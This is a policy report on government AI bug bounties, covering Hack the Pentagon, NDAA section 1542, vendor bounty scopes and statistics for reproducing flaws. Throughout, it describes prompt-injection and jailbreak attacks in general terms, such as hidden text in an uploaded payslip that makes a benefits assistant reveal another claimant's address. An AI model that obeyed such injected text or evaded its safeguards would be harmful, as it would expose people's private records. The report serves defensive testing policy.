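# Government-run AI bug bounties: how agencies can contract for outside testing of the models they adopt

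## What an AI bug bounty is and how it differs from other testing

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws in a system, under published rules. Some bounties run for years and others for a few weeks. Technology companies were the first to use them, to catch security holes that their own staff had missed, and government agencies followed. An AI bug bounty covers AI systems, such as a chatbot on an agency's website or an assistant that drafts letters for its staff. A flaw here means any reproducible behaviour that breaks a stated requirement for security, safety or performance, whether or not a software bug causes it. For example, an assistant has a flaw if it shows one person's records to another, or if it repeatedly misstates the rules on sick pay when the agency has required accurate answers.

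Most agencies buy access to commercial models rather than build their own, so a government AI bug bounty depends partly on contracts. Researchers need lawful access to a company's system, and someone must be responsible for acting on what they report. The Pentagon already had seven years of experience with bounties on its own websites, a simpler target, when Congress ordered it to design an AI bounty in 2023.

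### Hack the Pentagon and the continuous bounty

The Department of Defense opened the US federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, on 18 April 2016. It invited researchers to attack a limited set of public-facing systems and hired HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, to recruit the researchers, sort their reports and handle the payments. By the department's count, 1,410 people signed up and the pilot drew 1,189 reports, the first of them 13 minutes after the start. The department accepted 138 as valid and unique, about one in nine. The contract cost $150,000, and roughly half of that went to the researchers.

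The US Digital Service (USDS), the White House technology team whose Pentagon branch ran the pilot, calculated that the bounty cost less than $1,100 per flaw. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* compares the total with an estimated $1 million for a comparable audit by an outside firm. The comparison calls for some caution because the estimate comes from the bounty's own sponsor, the department never bought the audit, and the contract price leaves out the staff who stood by to repair flaws as the reports arrived. USDS also reported that earlier penetration tests, in which testers attack a system as an intruder would, had missed all 138 flaws, which is harder to dispute.

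Bounties of this kind had a closing date. In December 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced one that would run for a year, with an option to extend. The office explained in *Continuous Bounty* (2023) that the operator, Bugcrowd, would start with invited researchers and the office's own public websites, and open the programme to everyone later. Bugcrowd could also have researchers searching all the department's public-facing systems for one specific critical vulnerability in less than 72 hours. An open-ended bounty suits systems that change after launch, including commercial models, which change whenever their developers release a new version. The office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* its existing programmes continue.

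### The alternatives to a bounty

Hack the Pentagon also prompted the department to write its first vulnerability disclosure policy, a published promise to accept reports of flaws and not to pursue people who follow the rules. Such policies usually offer no payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the cyber-defence of civilian agencies, made them compulsory for those agencies in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020). The directive requires an agency to authorise testing by the general public, not just by vetted researchers or US citizens, and lets it ask a reporter to delay publication only for a reasonable time. An agency that runs a bounty can invite only a few researchers it trusts. Neither CISA nor Russell Vought, then director of the White House budget office, required agencies to run bounties, though Vought encouraged them to consider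 it.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary or a careless user would. An agency can hire a firm to do this and pay it whether or not it finds anything. A bounty can be similar to hired testing. A comparison of methods attached to *Improving Vulnerability Identification, Management, and Remediation* (Vought, 2020) lists a private bounty and a standard penetration test as having the same visibility and the same narrow scope. They differ in their incentives, since the bounty offers researchers recognition or a high-value reward, while the penetration tester works under an ordinary contract.

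Governments also evaluate models themselves. In the United States, a small Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does much of this work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. According to CAISI, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine capabilities that matter to national security. But an office that pays out benefits runs a model with its safeguards on and a supplier's instructions added, so it learns little about its own assistant from a test of the bare model. In March 2026 the Pentagon sought something closer to its own uses, a tool for testing any vendor's model against criteria the government sets, according to Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*.

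| Method | Who tests | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who sees the results | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers, open or by invitation | The agency, often through a bounty operator | A valid, new report within scope | The agency and operator; the public later, if the rules allow | Flaws outside the scope, or too laborious for the reward |
| Disclosure policy | Anyone | Usually nobody | Nothing; the reporter may get public thanks | The agency; the public once the reporter publishes | Flaws that nobody has a reason to look for |
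| Contracted red team | A hired firm | The agency | The work agreed in the contract | The agency and the firm | Attacks that a small team lacks the time or background to try |
| Government evaluation | Government staff | The government, from its own budget | Nothing; staff draw salaries | The government and usually the developer; the public only if the government publishes | Flaws that arise in one agency's particular set-up |

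Publication is the least dependable entry in the table. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* that CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. An agency that relied on those evaluations to choose a model would have to ask for them privately.

One weakness of bounties, which CISA noted in 2020, is that money attracts poor reports as well as good ones. AI writing tools have since made poor reports almost effortless to produce. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a 334 per cent rise in Bugcrowd's queue over three weeks. It also reports that curl, a widely used open-source project, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. In response, some operators demand a working demonstration of each bug,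 some take a deposit, and some cap the number of reports a newcomer may file.

Such rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never file a report. Oyama and colleagues modelled the race between the two groups mathematically. In their model, researchers join a programme until the expected reward no longer justifies the effort, so stricter rules shrink the pool, from about 26 experts to about 9 in the main worked example. Attackers then find more of the serious bugs first, but the sponsor saves on triage, the work of checking whether a report is valid, new and serious. The rules benefit the sponsor only when the triage burden exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leave it worse off. That threshold rises with the damage a breach would do. The model uses assumed values and a fixed reward, so its numbers are not reliable estimates, but an agency that holds sensitive records has reason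 to examine its operator's entry rules closely before accepting them.

### A target the agency does not own

A hypothetical benefits agency wants an assistant to answer claimants' questions and summarise the documents they upload. It signs a contract with a reseller that has built the assistant on a commercial model. A separate company, the developer, trained the model and controls it. The model runs in the data centres of a fourth party, the cloud host. The reseller is the supplier, meaning the company that holds the contract with the agency, and the agency may have no contract with the developer.

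| Party | What it controls | A flaw it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency | The records and guidance the assistant can read, and who may use it | An outdated guide that leads to wrong answers about eligibility |
| Reseller | The assistant's standing instructions, its filters and its link to the case files | A filter that lets through commands hidden in an uploaded payslip |
| Developer | The model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its built-in safeguards, and the timing of new versions | The model's tendency to obey commands hidden in documents |
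| Cloud host | Servers, accounts, logs and the separation between customers | A server setting that exposes stored conversations |

Suppose a researcher uploads a payslip containing invisible text, and the assistant obeys the text and reveals another claimant's address. An agency could authorise such a test and repair the fault on its own website, but it may be able to do neither for an assistant supplied by a vendor. In its 2020 directive, CISA warned agencies that they may lack the authority to permit tests of cloud or software services they merely use, and told them to leave a system out of their disclosure policies if the vendor refuses permission. Its rule of thumb was to ask of any vulnerability "who would be responsible for fixing it?" In the payslip case, the agency could limit which records the assistant can reach, the reseller could tighten the filter, and the developer could train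 the model to resist such instructions. CISA foresaw that responsibility might be divided in this way, and advised agencies to have at least a way to relay problems to the provider.

Flaws in a model also take longer to repair than flaws in ordinary software. In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software vulnerabilities within three days, CyberScoop reported. The deadline applies to vulnerabilities in publicly exposed systems that attackers are already exploiting, can exploit automatically and can use to take control. Cloud providers must be able to meet the same requirements to keep their certification from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. That gives the benefits agency some assurance about the host's servers, but it is harder to see how a three-day deadline would work for the model. Learned weights can't be fixed by correcting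 one faulty line, so the developer has to retrain the model or put a new safeguard around it, and the developer decides when. Meanwhile, the agency can restrict the assistant or switch it off.

The developer also sells the same model to other customers, who may share the flaw. A researcher who publishes the payslip trick to warn claimants may also give attackers a method that works on a bank's assistant. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each affected company separately. The channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took reports only on those companies' own systems. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but most forms collected only the model's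 name. Someone testing the benefits assistant from outside might not know even the name.

A model's output can also differ from one attempt to the next with identical input, whereas a broken login page usually fails the same way every time. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured how repetition affects attacks like the payslip one, in which hidden instructions divert an AI agent to a harmful task. Across five such tasks, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on a single try. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 per cent. The model tested dates from October 2024 and today's models may resist far better, but repeating an attack still raises the chance that it works at least once. If an attack works on 5 per cent of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 25 is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or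 about 72 per cent. An official who tried that attack once to check a researcher's report would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and might reject a real flaw. A bounty on a model therefore has to specify how many attempts a researcher should make and what success rate counts as reproducible.

### Two borderline cases

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of programmes that reward reports of biased AI systems, counts a programme as a bounty if it offers money to people outside the host organisation for finding and reporting such biases. Without the restriction to bias, the same test helps classify two programmes that people could easily take for government AI bounties.

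In 2026 the UK government ran a month of weekly hackathons in which AI models searched its code for vulnerabilities. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams across nine government organisations produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use. One team passed each codebase through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work, and a team member then checked every line. One critical weakness, in a repository behind a key digital service, let an outsider run commands on the machine that handled the code by posting a specially written comment. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

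The government organised its own teams for the hackathons and nobody earned a reward for a valid report, so this was not a bug bounty. Nor was it a test of an AI system, since the teams used their models to search ordinary public source code. The phrase "AI bug bounty" can mean a search for flaws in AI or a search for flaws using AI, and the hackathons were the second kind. They would have been a bounty if the government had paid outside researchers for each valid finding, whatever tools the researchers used. Comparing their low cost with Hack the Pentagon's also needs care. The £13,000 covers tokens but not salaries, and the 407 findings include some that departments already knew about and had under control, whereas the Pentagon's 138 were all new. The UK teams could also read the code they were testing, while a benefits agency that buys an assistant through a reseller normally couldn't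 inspect the developer's model in this way.

Suppose the developer of the benefits agency's model runs its own bug bounty, paying outsiders for valid reports under published rules. The developer, not the agency, chooses the scope, which may exclude the flaws that worry the agency most. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, in scope only 17 per cent of the time. A report of a wrong answer about eligibility would therefore seldom earn a researcher anything. The bounty also wouldn't ordinarily cover the reseller's filters or the agency's own guidance. Reports go to the developer, which need not tell the agency about them unless a contract requires it. The agency benefits from each repair, but it may first learn of a flaw when a new version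 of the model starts answering claimants differently.

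## The 2023 US law on a Pentagon AI bug bounty

In December 2023 Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, the annual law that sets defence policy. Section 1542 orders CDAO to design a bug bounty in which outsiders would test the AI models the Pentagon adopts. It also orders the Secretary of Defense to make sure that contracts allow for the bounty, but lets CDAO decide whether to run it.

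### What section 1542 requires

The main duty is to design a programme. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), CDAO had 180 days from 22 December 2023, or until 19 June 2024, to develop a bounty for "foundational artificial intelligence models" that the department is integrating into its missions and operations. The duty is subject to the availability of appropriations, which come from separate laws, so CDAO could have put off the work if it had no funds for it. Since CDAO was already running bounties on the department's websites, a lack of funds would be a better reason for not paying researchers than for not writing a plan.

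CDAO may work with other federal agencies that have expertise in cybersecurity and AI, and it "may carry out" the programme once it has designed one. Under the next section of the act, by contrast, the Secretary "shall establish" a prize competition within 270 days for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content. Congress evidently chose not to require the department to run the bounty, so CDAO could comply by designing the programme and never carrying it out.

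The contract provision requires the Secretary to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that any contract the department enters into allows for participation in the bounty. This duty falls on the Secretary, and suppliers have no obligation until a contracting officer puts a clause in their contract. The provision also covers only the bounty that CDAO develops under the same section of the law, so if CDAO never develops one, a clause that a supplier has signed has no effect.

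Another provision makes clear that the department does not have to use any foundational model, or run the bounty before it adopts one. Section 1544 of the same act, which covers another kind of testing, requires the department to check its AI technology against a testing framework, fix whatever fails, and stop using anything it cannot fix until a fix becomes possible. Section 1542 imposes no such requirements when a model does badly in the bounty.

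CDAO also had a year, until 22 December 2024, to brief the congressional defence committees on the bounties it "considers relevant" and on its long-term plans for them. That wording would let the office spend much of the briefing on its bounties for ordinary websites. A briefing may also leave no public document. By contrast, Congress ordered a study of weaknesses in military AI in section 1545 and asked for an unclassified final report.

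### How the contract duty lost its force

The section began as a short bill, S. 2502, which Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced on 26 July 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023*. The act keeps much of the bill's wording, with a few important changes.

| Provision | S. 2502 as introduced | Section 1542 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What the bounty covers | Foundational AI "products" | Foundational AI "models" |
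| Definition of those terms | None | A one-sentence definition |
| Designing the bounty | Required within 180 days | Required within 180 days, if appropriations are available |
| Running the bounty | Optional | Optional |
| Contracts | Every contract must allow participation | Every contract must allow participation, "as may be appropriate" |
| Bounty required before adoption | No | No |
| Briefing to Congress | Within a year | Within a year |

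On 27 July, a day after Rounds introduced his bill, the Senate passed its version of the defence act with a bounty amendment that already qualified the provision on contracts with the words "as may be appropriate", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI 'Group of Four' amendments package in Senate NDAA*. Rounds was one of the amendment's four sponsors. The House version had no bounty, but the two chambers' compromise in December kept the Senate's idea, as DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program* reported. The senators who wanted the bounty had therefore accepted the qualifier months before the compromise, rather than conceding it to the House in negotiations.

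The added words had a practical purpose. Read literally, S. 2502 would have required an AI bounty clause even in contracts for boots and diesel fuel. The added words let the department leave the clause out of such contracts, but they also let it leave the clause out of a contract for a language model. The act sets no test for what is appropriate and does not require anyone to record a reason. A contracting officer can therefore agree to drop the clause when a reluctant supplier asks, whereas under the original bill the officer could have answered that the law left no choice.

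Congress could have excluded purchases of boots and diesel by limiting the duty to AI contracts. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand took that approach to a related problem in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require a contract clause obliging suppliers of the most significant models, as designated by the Secretary, to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour. The department would have to include the clause in new AI contracts starting 30 days after enactment and add it to older ones within 90 days. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

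Gillibrand's bill also covers any "other agreement" for AI, whereas section 1542 mentions only contracts. The difference could matter because the Pentagon buys some new technology through "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Her clause would not replace a bounty, since it would require companies to report what they discover themselves but give outside researchers no right to examine the systems. It shows that Congress can draft a binding duty for AI contracts without imposing it on suppliers of unrelated goods.

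Even Rounds's stricter wording left unclear what it means for a contract to "allow" participation. The contract might only have to avoid forbidding testing, or the supplier might have to agree in advance to let the department enter its product in the bounty. Under the first reading, a supplier could still refuse to give researchers test accounts and could enforce terms of use that ban attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

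Resellers create another gap. Suppose a military benefits office bought the same assistant as the civilian agency in the hypothetical case. Its contract would be with the reseller, which cannot authorise attacks on the developer's model unless the developer has agreed to them. Neither S. 2502 nor section 1542 requires a supplier to impose the same term on its subcontractors (a "flow-down"). The law applies only to the defence department, so the civilian benefits agency would have to write its own clause.

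### Which systems count as foundational models

The act defines a foundational model as "an adaptive generative model" that is trained on a broad range of unlabelled data and can do different tasks "with minimal fine-tuning" (further training for a particular task). "Adaptive" is best read as "adaptable", which fits the rest of the definition. If it meant a model that keeps learning while people use it, the definition would exclude most commercial models, because their weights stay fixed between releases.

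Suppose a company fine-tunes a commercial language model on maintenance records so that it can answer mechanics' questions. The original model fits the definition, and the fine-tuned version probably does too, because it still generates text, learned mostly from unlabelled data, and could be adapted to another job with a little more training. The supplier might object that the maintenance examples were labelled, but developers routinely use labelled examples or human ratings in the later stages of training, so this objection would exclude most of the models an agency might buy. The supplier might also object that the finished product does only one job. That objection is stronger, but only if the extra training has left the model unable to do much else.

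An image classifier that sorts drone photographs into trucks and tanks falls outside the law's definition, because it chooses a label instead of generating content and its developer would normally have trained it on pictures that people had already labelled. But the department could give the same photographs to a general-purpose model that accepts images, and the law does provide for a bounty on that model. Both systems might mistake a school bus for a military truck.

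Agents are harder to fit within the definition. An agent that arranges shipments might use one model to read requests, a second to search stock records and a third to place orders. Each may be a foundational model, but the flaw may lie in how they pass instructions to one another. Section 1545 uses the same definition and separately orders a study of how several AI applications interact. A supplier could argue that Congress named interactions there because the word "model" does not include them. CDAO could reply that section 1542 concerns models going into real operations, so researchers should test them as the department uses them. The section does not prevent CDAO from choosing a wider scope, but a supplier that had agreed only to tests of its model might refuse tests of the whole agent. Rounds's original word, "products", would have better suited both agents and the benefits assistant,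 whose filters and standing instructions are not part of the model.

A new version of a model released after the contract award would normally meet the definition itself, but the contract duty applies when the department enters into a contract, and an update does not create a new one. If the clause allows tests of a named version, researchers could lose their permission when the developer replaces it. A clause that covers the model and its successors avoids this. The section also refers to models "being integrated" into the department's work, so a supplier might argue that the programme no longer covers a model that has been in use for years. A replacement version would weaken that argument, since the department has to integrate the new version too.

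### What the department did next

There appears to be no public record that CDAO developed the section 1542 bounty, briefed Congress on it, paid for it or ran it, and no public contract containing the clause has come to light. CDAO may still have acted, and the record may be in budget documents, contract databases or its own web pages. Only a thorough search of those sources, or an answer from CDAO or the committees, could settle the question.

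The absence of a public record is also stronger evidence on some points than on others. CDAO could have written a design and briefed the committees on it without publishing either. It could have paid for the work from a general budget line, and the department does not publish the full text of every contract. An open bounty would be much harder to miss, because it has to advertise for researchers. An invitation-only bounty could attract little notice, although CDAO did publicise its invitation-only continuous bounty in 2023. Most likely, no open bounty took place under section 1542. It is not known whether the office met its two firm duties, to design a programme and to brief Congress.

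Two other CDAO programmes could be mistaken for this one. The continuous bounty began with the office's public websites, not AI models. A separate exercise in early 2024 paid people to find bias in language models, starting with open-source chatbots, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). It opened on 29 January, five weeks after the act became law, but CDAO had already asked companies to bid for the work the previous July, as DefenseScoop noted. Testing an open-source model doesn't usually require a supplier's consent, so the exercise could not show whether the contract provision worked. CDAO could still have described both programmes to Congress as "relevant" bounties.

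The Pentagon's use of commercial models has grown since Congress wrote section 1542, when the department was still exploring possible uses of generative AI through a group called Task Force Lima. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal started with Google's Gemini, and the department later added models from other companies, including OpenAI. Section 1542 describes models of this kind, but it let the department open the portal without a bounty. A flaw in one of these models could now affect staff across the department. The portal could also make a bounty easier to run, because CDAO could give researchers test accounts in one place and would negotiate with fewer suppliers than if every office bought its own model.

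### Later defence laws and bills

The defence act is a natural place to look for a stronger provision. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. Section 1512, the provision closest to the bounty, became law in the same month that GenAI.mil opened.

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must address a list of threats to AI models, including jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and prompt injection, the method behind the payslip trick in the hypothetical case. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A bounty could be one way to meet those standards, but the section does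 not mention bounties or outside researchers, or require any contract clause.

Section 1512 also required a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. Three weeks before that date, the department had still not submitted the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The report must identify gaps in the department's defences and any further legal powers or money it needs. If officials had found that suppliers were refusing outside tests, the report was an obvious place to ask Congress for a firmer contractual duty to allow them. The law does not require the department to publish the report, so the public might not learn whether officials made such a request.

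A House subcommittee's draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* resembles the part of a bounty that deals with reports once they arrive. It would create a central programme to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and see that someone acts on them. An official would sort each report by whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In the most serious category, the department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that the fix was in place before continuing to use the system, a requirement that section 1542 lacks.

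The draft does not provide for finding flaws. It offers no rewards, and its protected reporting channel is open to service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors, but not to independent researchers. The law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the draft bars adverse contract action only when it rests on the report "alone", so contractors may find the protection weaker than they would like. The firm also suggested that companies might hesitate to share unfinished models with the department if broad reporting rules applied to them. A bounty that covered unreleased models could meet the same reluctance.

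The House draft would also have CDAO set up a framework for quickly bringing new AI models onto the department's shared platforms. Faster adoption would leave less time for testing before launch, making later testing more important. The provisions listed in the subcommittee's draft do not include a bounty. The full House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 with the reporting programme included, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

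It is less clear whether the Senate's bill contains a bounty. PolicyRisk's *S4784*, a summary of that bill, lists a strategy for using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, along with a senior official responsible for adversarial AI. The strategy would use AI to search for flaws, as the UK hackathons did, but would not in itself let outsiders test the department's models.

The Senate's work on the bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. The negotiators could still add a bounty or strengthen the old contract provision. If they do neither, CDAO's bounty and the department's contract clause will both remain optional under section 1542.

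## What counts as a flaw and what earns a reward

An agency that runs a bounty has to say in advance which findings it will pay for. Section 1542 leaves that choice to CDAO, and AI companies that run their own bounties differ in what they pay for. The choice depends largely on the kind of finding, because only some flaws have a single owner and a repair that a tester can confirm.

### Four kinds of finding

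A software vulnerability around the model is an ordinary security hole in the servers, accounts or programs that connect the model to its users. Suppose one claimant could open another's stored conversations by changing a number in a web address. The reseller could fix the access check, and a tester could confirm the fix by trying the same address again.

An attack through the model, such as the payslip with invisible text, exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions. If the assistant could open only the current claimant's file, no hidden text could make it reveal someone else's address. Retraining the model is a weaker fix because it usually lowers an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero.

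A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. If the developer blocks the wording in a report, a slightly different wording may still work. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty partly because a model may have infinitely many of them and stopping them all may be infeasible.

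The last kind of flaw, a harmful or biased answer to an ordinary user, involves no attacker. For example, a claimant might ask how long she has to appeal and get the wrong number of days. The agency can repair this if its guide is out of date, the reseller can if the assistant looked up the wrong guide, and the developer can if the model misread the right one. No model answers every question correctly, so the agency can tell whether the flaw is fixed only if it has set an acceptable error rate, such as one wrong answer in 1,000 on appeal deadlines.

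Bias is harder to establish because it may not show in any single conversation. Suppose the assistant asks for extra documents from 12 per cent of claimants in one ethnic group and from 8 per cent of otherwise identical claimants in another. A screenshot of one conversation could not show that difference. A researcher would need nearly 900 test conversations per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

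| Kind of finding | Example | Who can repair it | What "fixed" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability around the model | A web address that opens another claimant's conversations | Reseller or cloud host | The same steps no longer work |
| Attack through the model | Hidden text in a payslip | Agency and reseller can limit the damage; developer can make the model more resistant | Clear for the damage, a matter of degree for the model |
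| Safeguard bypass | A wording that gets the model to answer a forbidden question | Mainly the developer; the reseller can add filters | The reported method fails, though variants may work |
| Harmful or biased answer | A wrong appeal deadline | Agency, reseller or developer, depending on the cause | The error rate falls below a stated limit |

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its policy on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) assigns the numbers to technical vulnerabilities but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses, and it generally excludes flaws on its own servers. An agency that watched the catalogue would therefore learn little about flaws in a model that OpenAI hosts, even conventional ones.

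Some reports fit two categories. Suppose a researcher gets the benefits assistant to print its standing instructions, which contain a password for the case files. Getting the assistant to print them is a safeguard bypass, but the harm comes from storing a password where the model can read it, which is a software vulnerability. It makes sense to classify the report by the control that should have prevented the harm. The reseller can then move the password without waiting for a model that never reveals its instructions.

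### What the companies pay for

OpenAI used to exclude model safety issues from its bug bounty. In its 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, it explained that they were not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sent them to a separate form. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans.

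OpenAI pays for reports of an outsider's text hijacking a user's agent only if the behaviour recurs at least 50 per cent of the time. It considers flaws outside the listed categories case by case, looking for a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix. It does not pay for general jailbreaks, such as getting the chatbot to swear or to repeat what a search engine would easily find.

The payslip attack shows how far company rules differ. Suppose each company had built the benefits assistant itself. OpenAI would probably pay if the attack worked at least half the time. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes attacks of this type that affect only the attacker. The payslip attack could qualify because it exposes another claimant.

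Google's position on prompt injection is less clear. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it as out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* names it among the risks the programme focuses on. Most likely, Google pays for certain consequences of an injection, such as a leak of sensitive data without the user's approval, and not for the injection alone.

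The code-hosting company GitHub would probably reject the report if a caseworker had uploaded the payslip. Its rules hold users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool. That may be fair to programmers, who can decline to open a stranger's code. But caseworkers have to open what claimants send them, so a benefits agency that copied this exclusion would leave out one of the attacks it is most likely to face.

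| Programme | What it pays for | What it leaves out | Highest advertised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security holes in products such as ChatGPT | Safety issues, which go to the safety bounty | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, proprietary leaks, evasion of account controls | General jailbreaks | $7,500 at launch |
| OpenAI biological bounty (private) | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Other subjects | $50,000 |
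| Anthropic model safety bounty (by application) | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Ordinary software flaws, which have their own channel | $35,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Data leaks, changes to a victim's account, theft of model weights | Jailbreaks and other content issues | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Security flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot | Content issues, leaked standing instructions, flaws in OpenAI's models | $30,000, with more at Microsoft's discretion |

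Conventional security flaws earn the most. OpenAI widened the gap in November 2026, when it more than quadrupled the midpoints of its security rewards on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). In OpenAI's own example, reported in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would have earned $6,500 before and could now earn $51,577. OpenAI's safety bounty paid at most $7,500 when it opened, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code, but at most $8,000 for one that manipulates the model's responses.

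The gap may be reasonable, since an account takeover exposes everything a user has stored and the company can fix the flaw permanently. But it gives researchers with limited time a reason to look at login pages first. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by March 2026 OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in three years. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an online essay, reports that the safety bounty had rewarded six when it was written, and that the average payment over the preceding three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people may know about the programme or that the company may interpret the rules narrowly.

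Companies pay well for jailbreaks when the possible harm is grave and they can measure success. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many questions. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and pays them according to how accurate and detailed the model's answers are. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions in a fixed test. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biological bounty permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000, and it may pay smaller sums for partial success (OpenAI 2026).

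A fixed question set gives both sides the same measure of success, and the benefits agency could use one to identify wrong answers. Its lawyers might approve answers to 200 common questions about appeals and sick pay, and the agency could then reward researchers who find everyday phrasings of those questions that the assistant answers incorrectly.

The agency would have less reason than Anthropic to keep flaws secret. Researchers in Anthropic's bounty program sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal even a jailbreak that the company has already fixed. That is understandable when the jailbreak concerns biological weapons. But if the agency's model gives people the wrong appeal deadline, the flaw is of little use to an attacker, and claimants who relied on that deadline need to know about the error.

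### How often a flaw must occur

Google's reviewers sometimes couldn't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a screen recording. They couldn't tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour occurred only "about once every hundred times". With a 50 per cent threshold, reviewers know when to stop, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify the number of trials, and that number makes a large difference.

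Suppose an agency runs each reported attack ten times and accepts those that work at least five times. If an attack's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of acceptance is the sum of C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) for *k* from 5 to 10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten trials succeed.

| True success rate | Accepted with 10 trials, pass mark 5 | Accepted with 100 trials, pass mark 50 |
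|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 41 million | Effectively never |
| 20% | 3% | Effectively never |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 80% | 99% | Effectively always |

An attack that works 40 per cent of the time should fail the test, but with ten trials it passes about 37 per cent of the time. One that works 60 per cent of the time should pass, but it fails about one test in six. Running a hundred trials removes most of these errors, except for attacks whose success rates are very close to the threshold.

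Researchers can also exploit a short test. If they are allowed to run three batches of ten and submit the best one, the attack that works 40 per cent of the time passes about 75 per cent of the time. The agency should therefore run the deciding trials itself and fix their number in advance. It also needs to test the version the researcher used, because closely related models can respond differently. Microsoft asks researchers for the conversation's identification number, which outsiders can supply more easily than the name of the model version.

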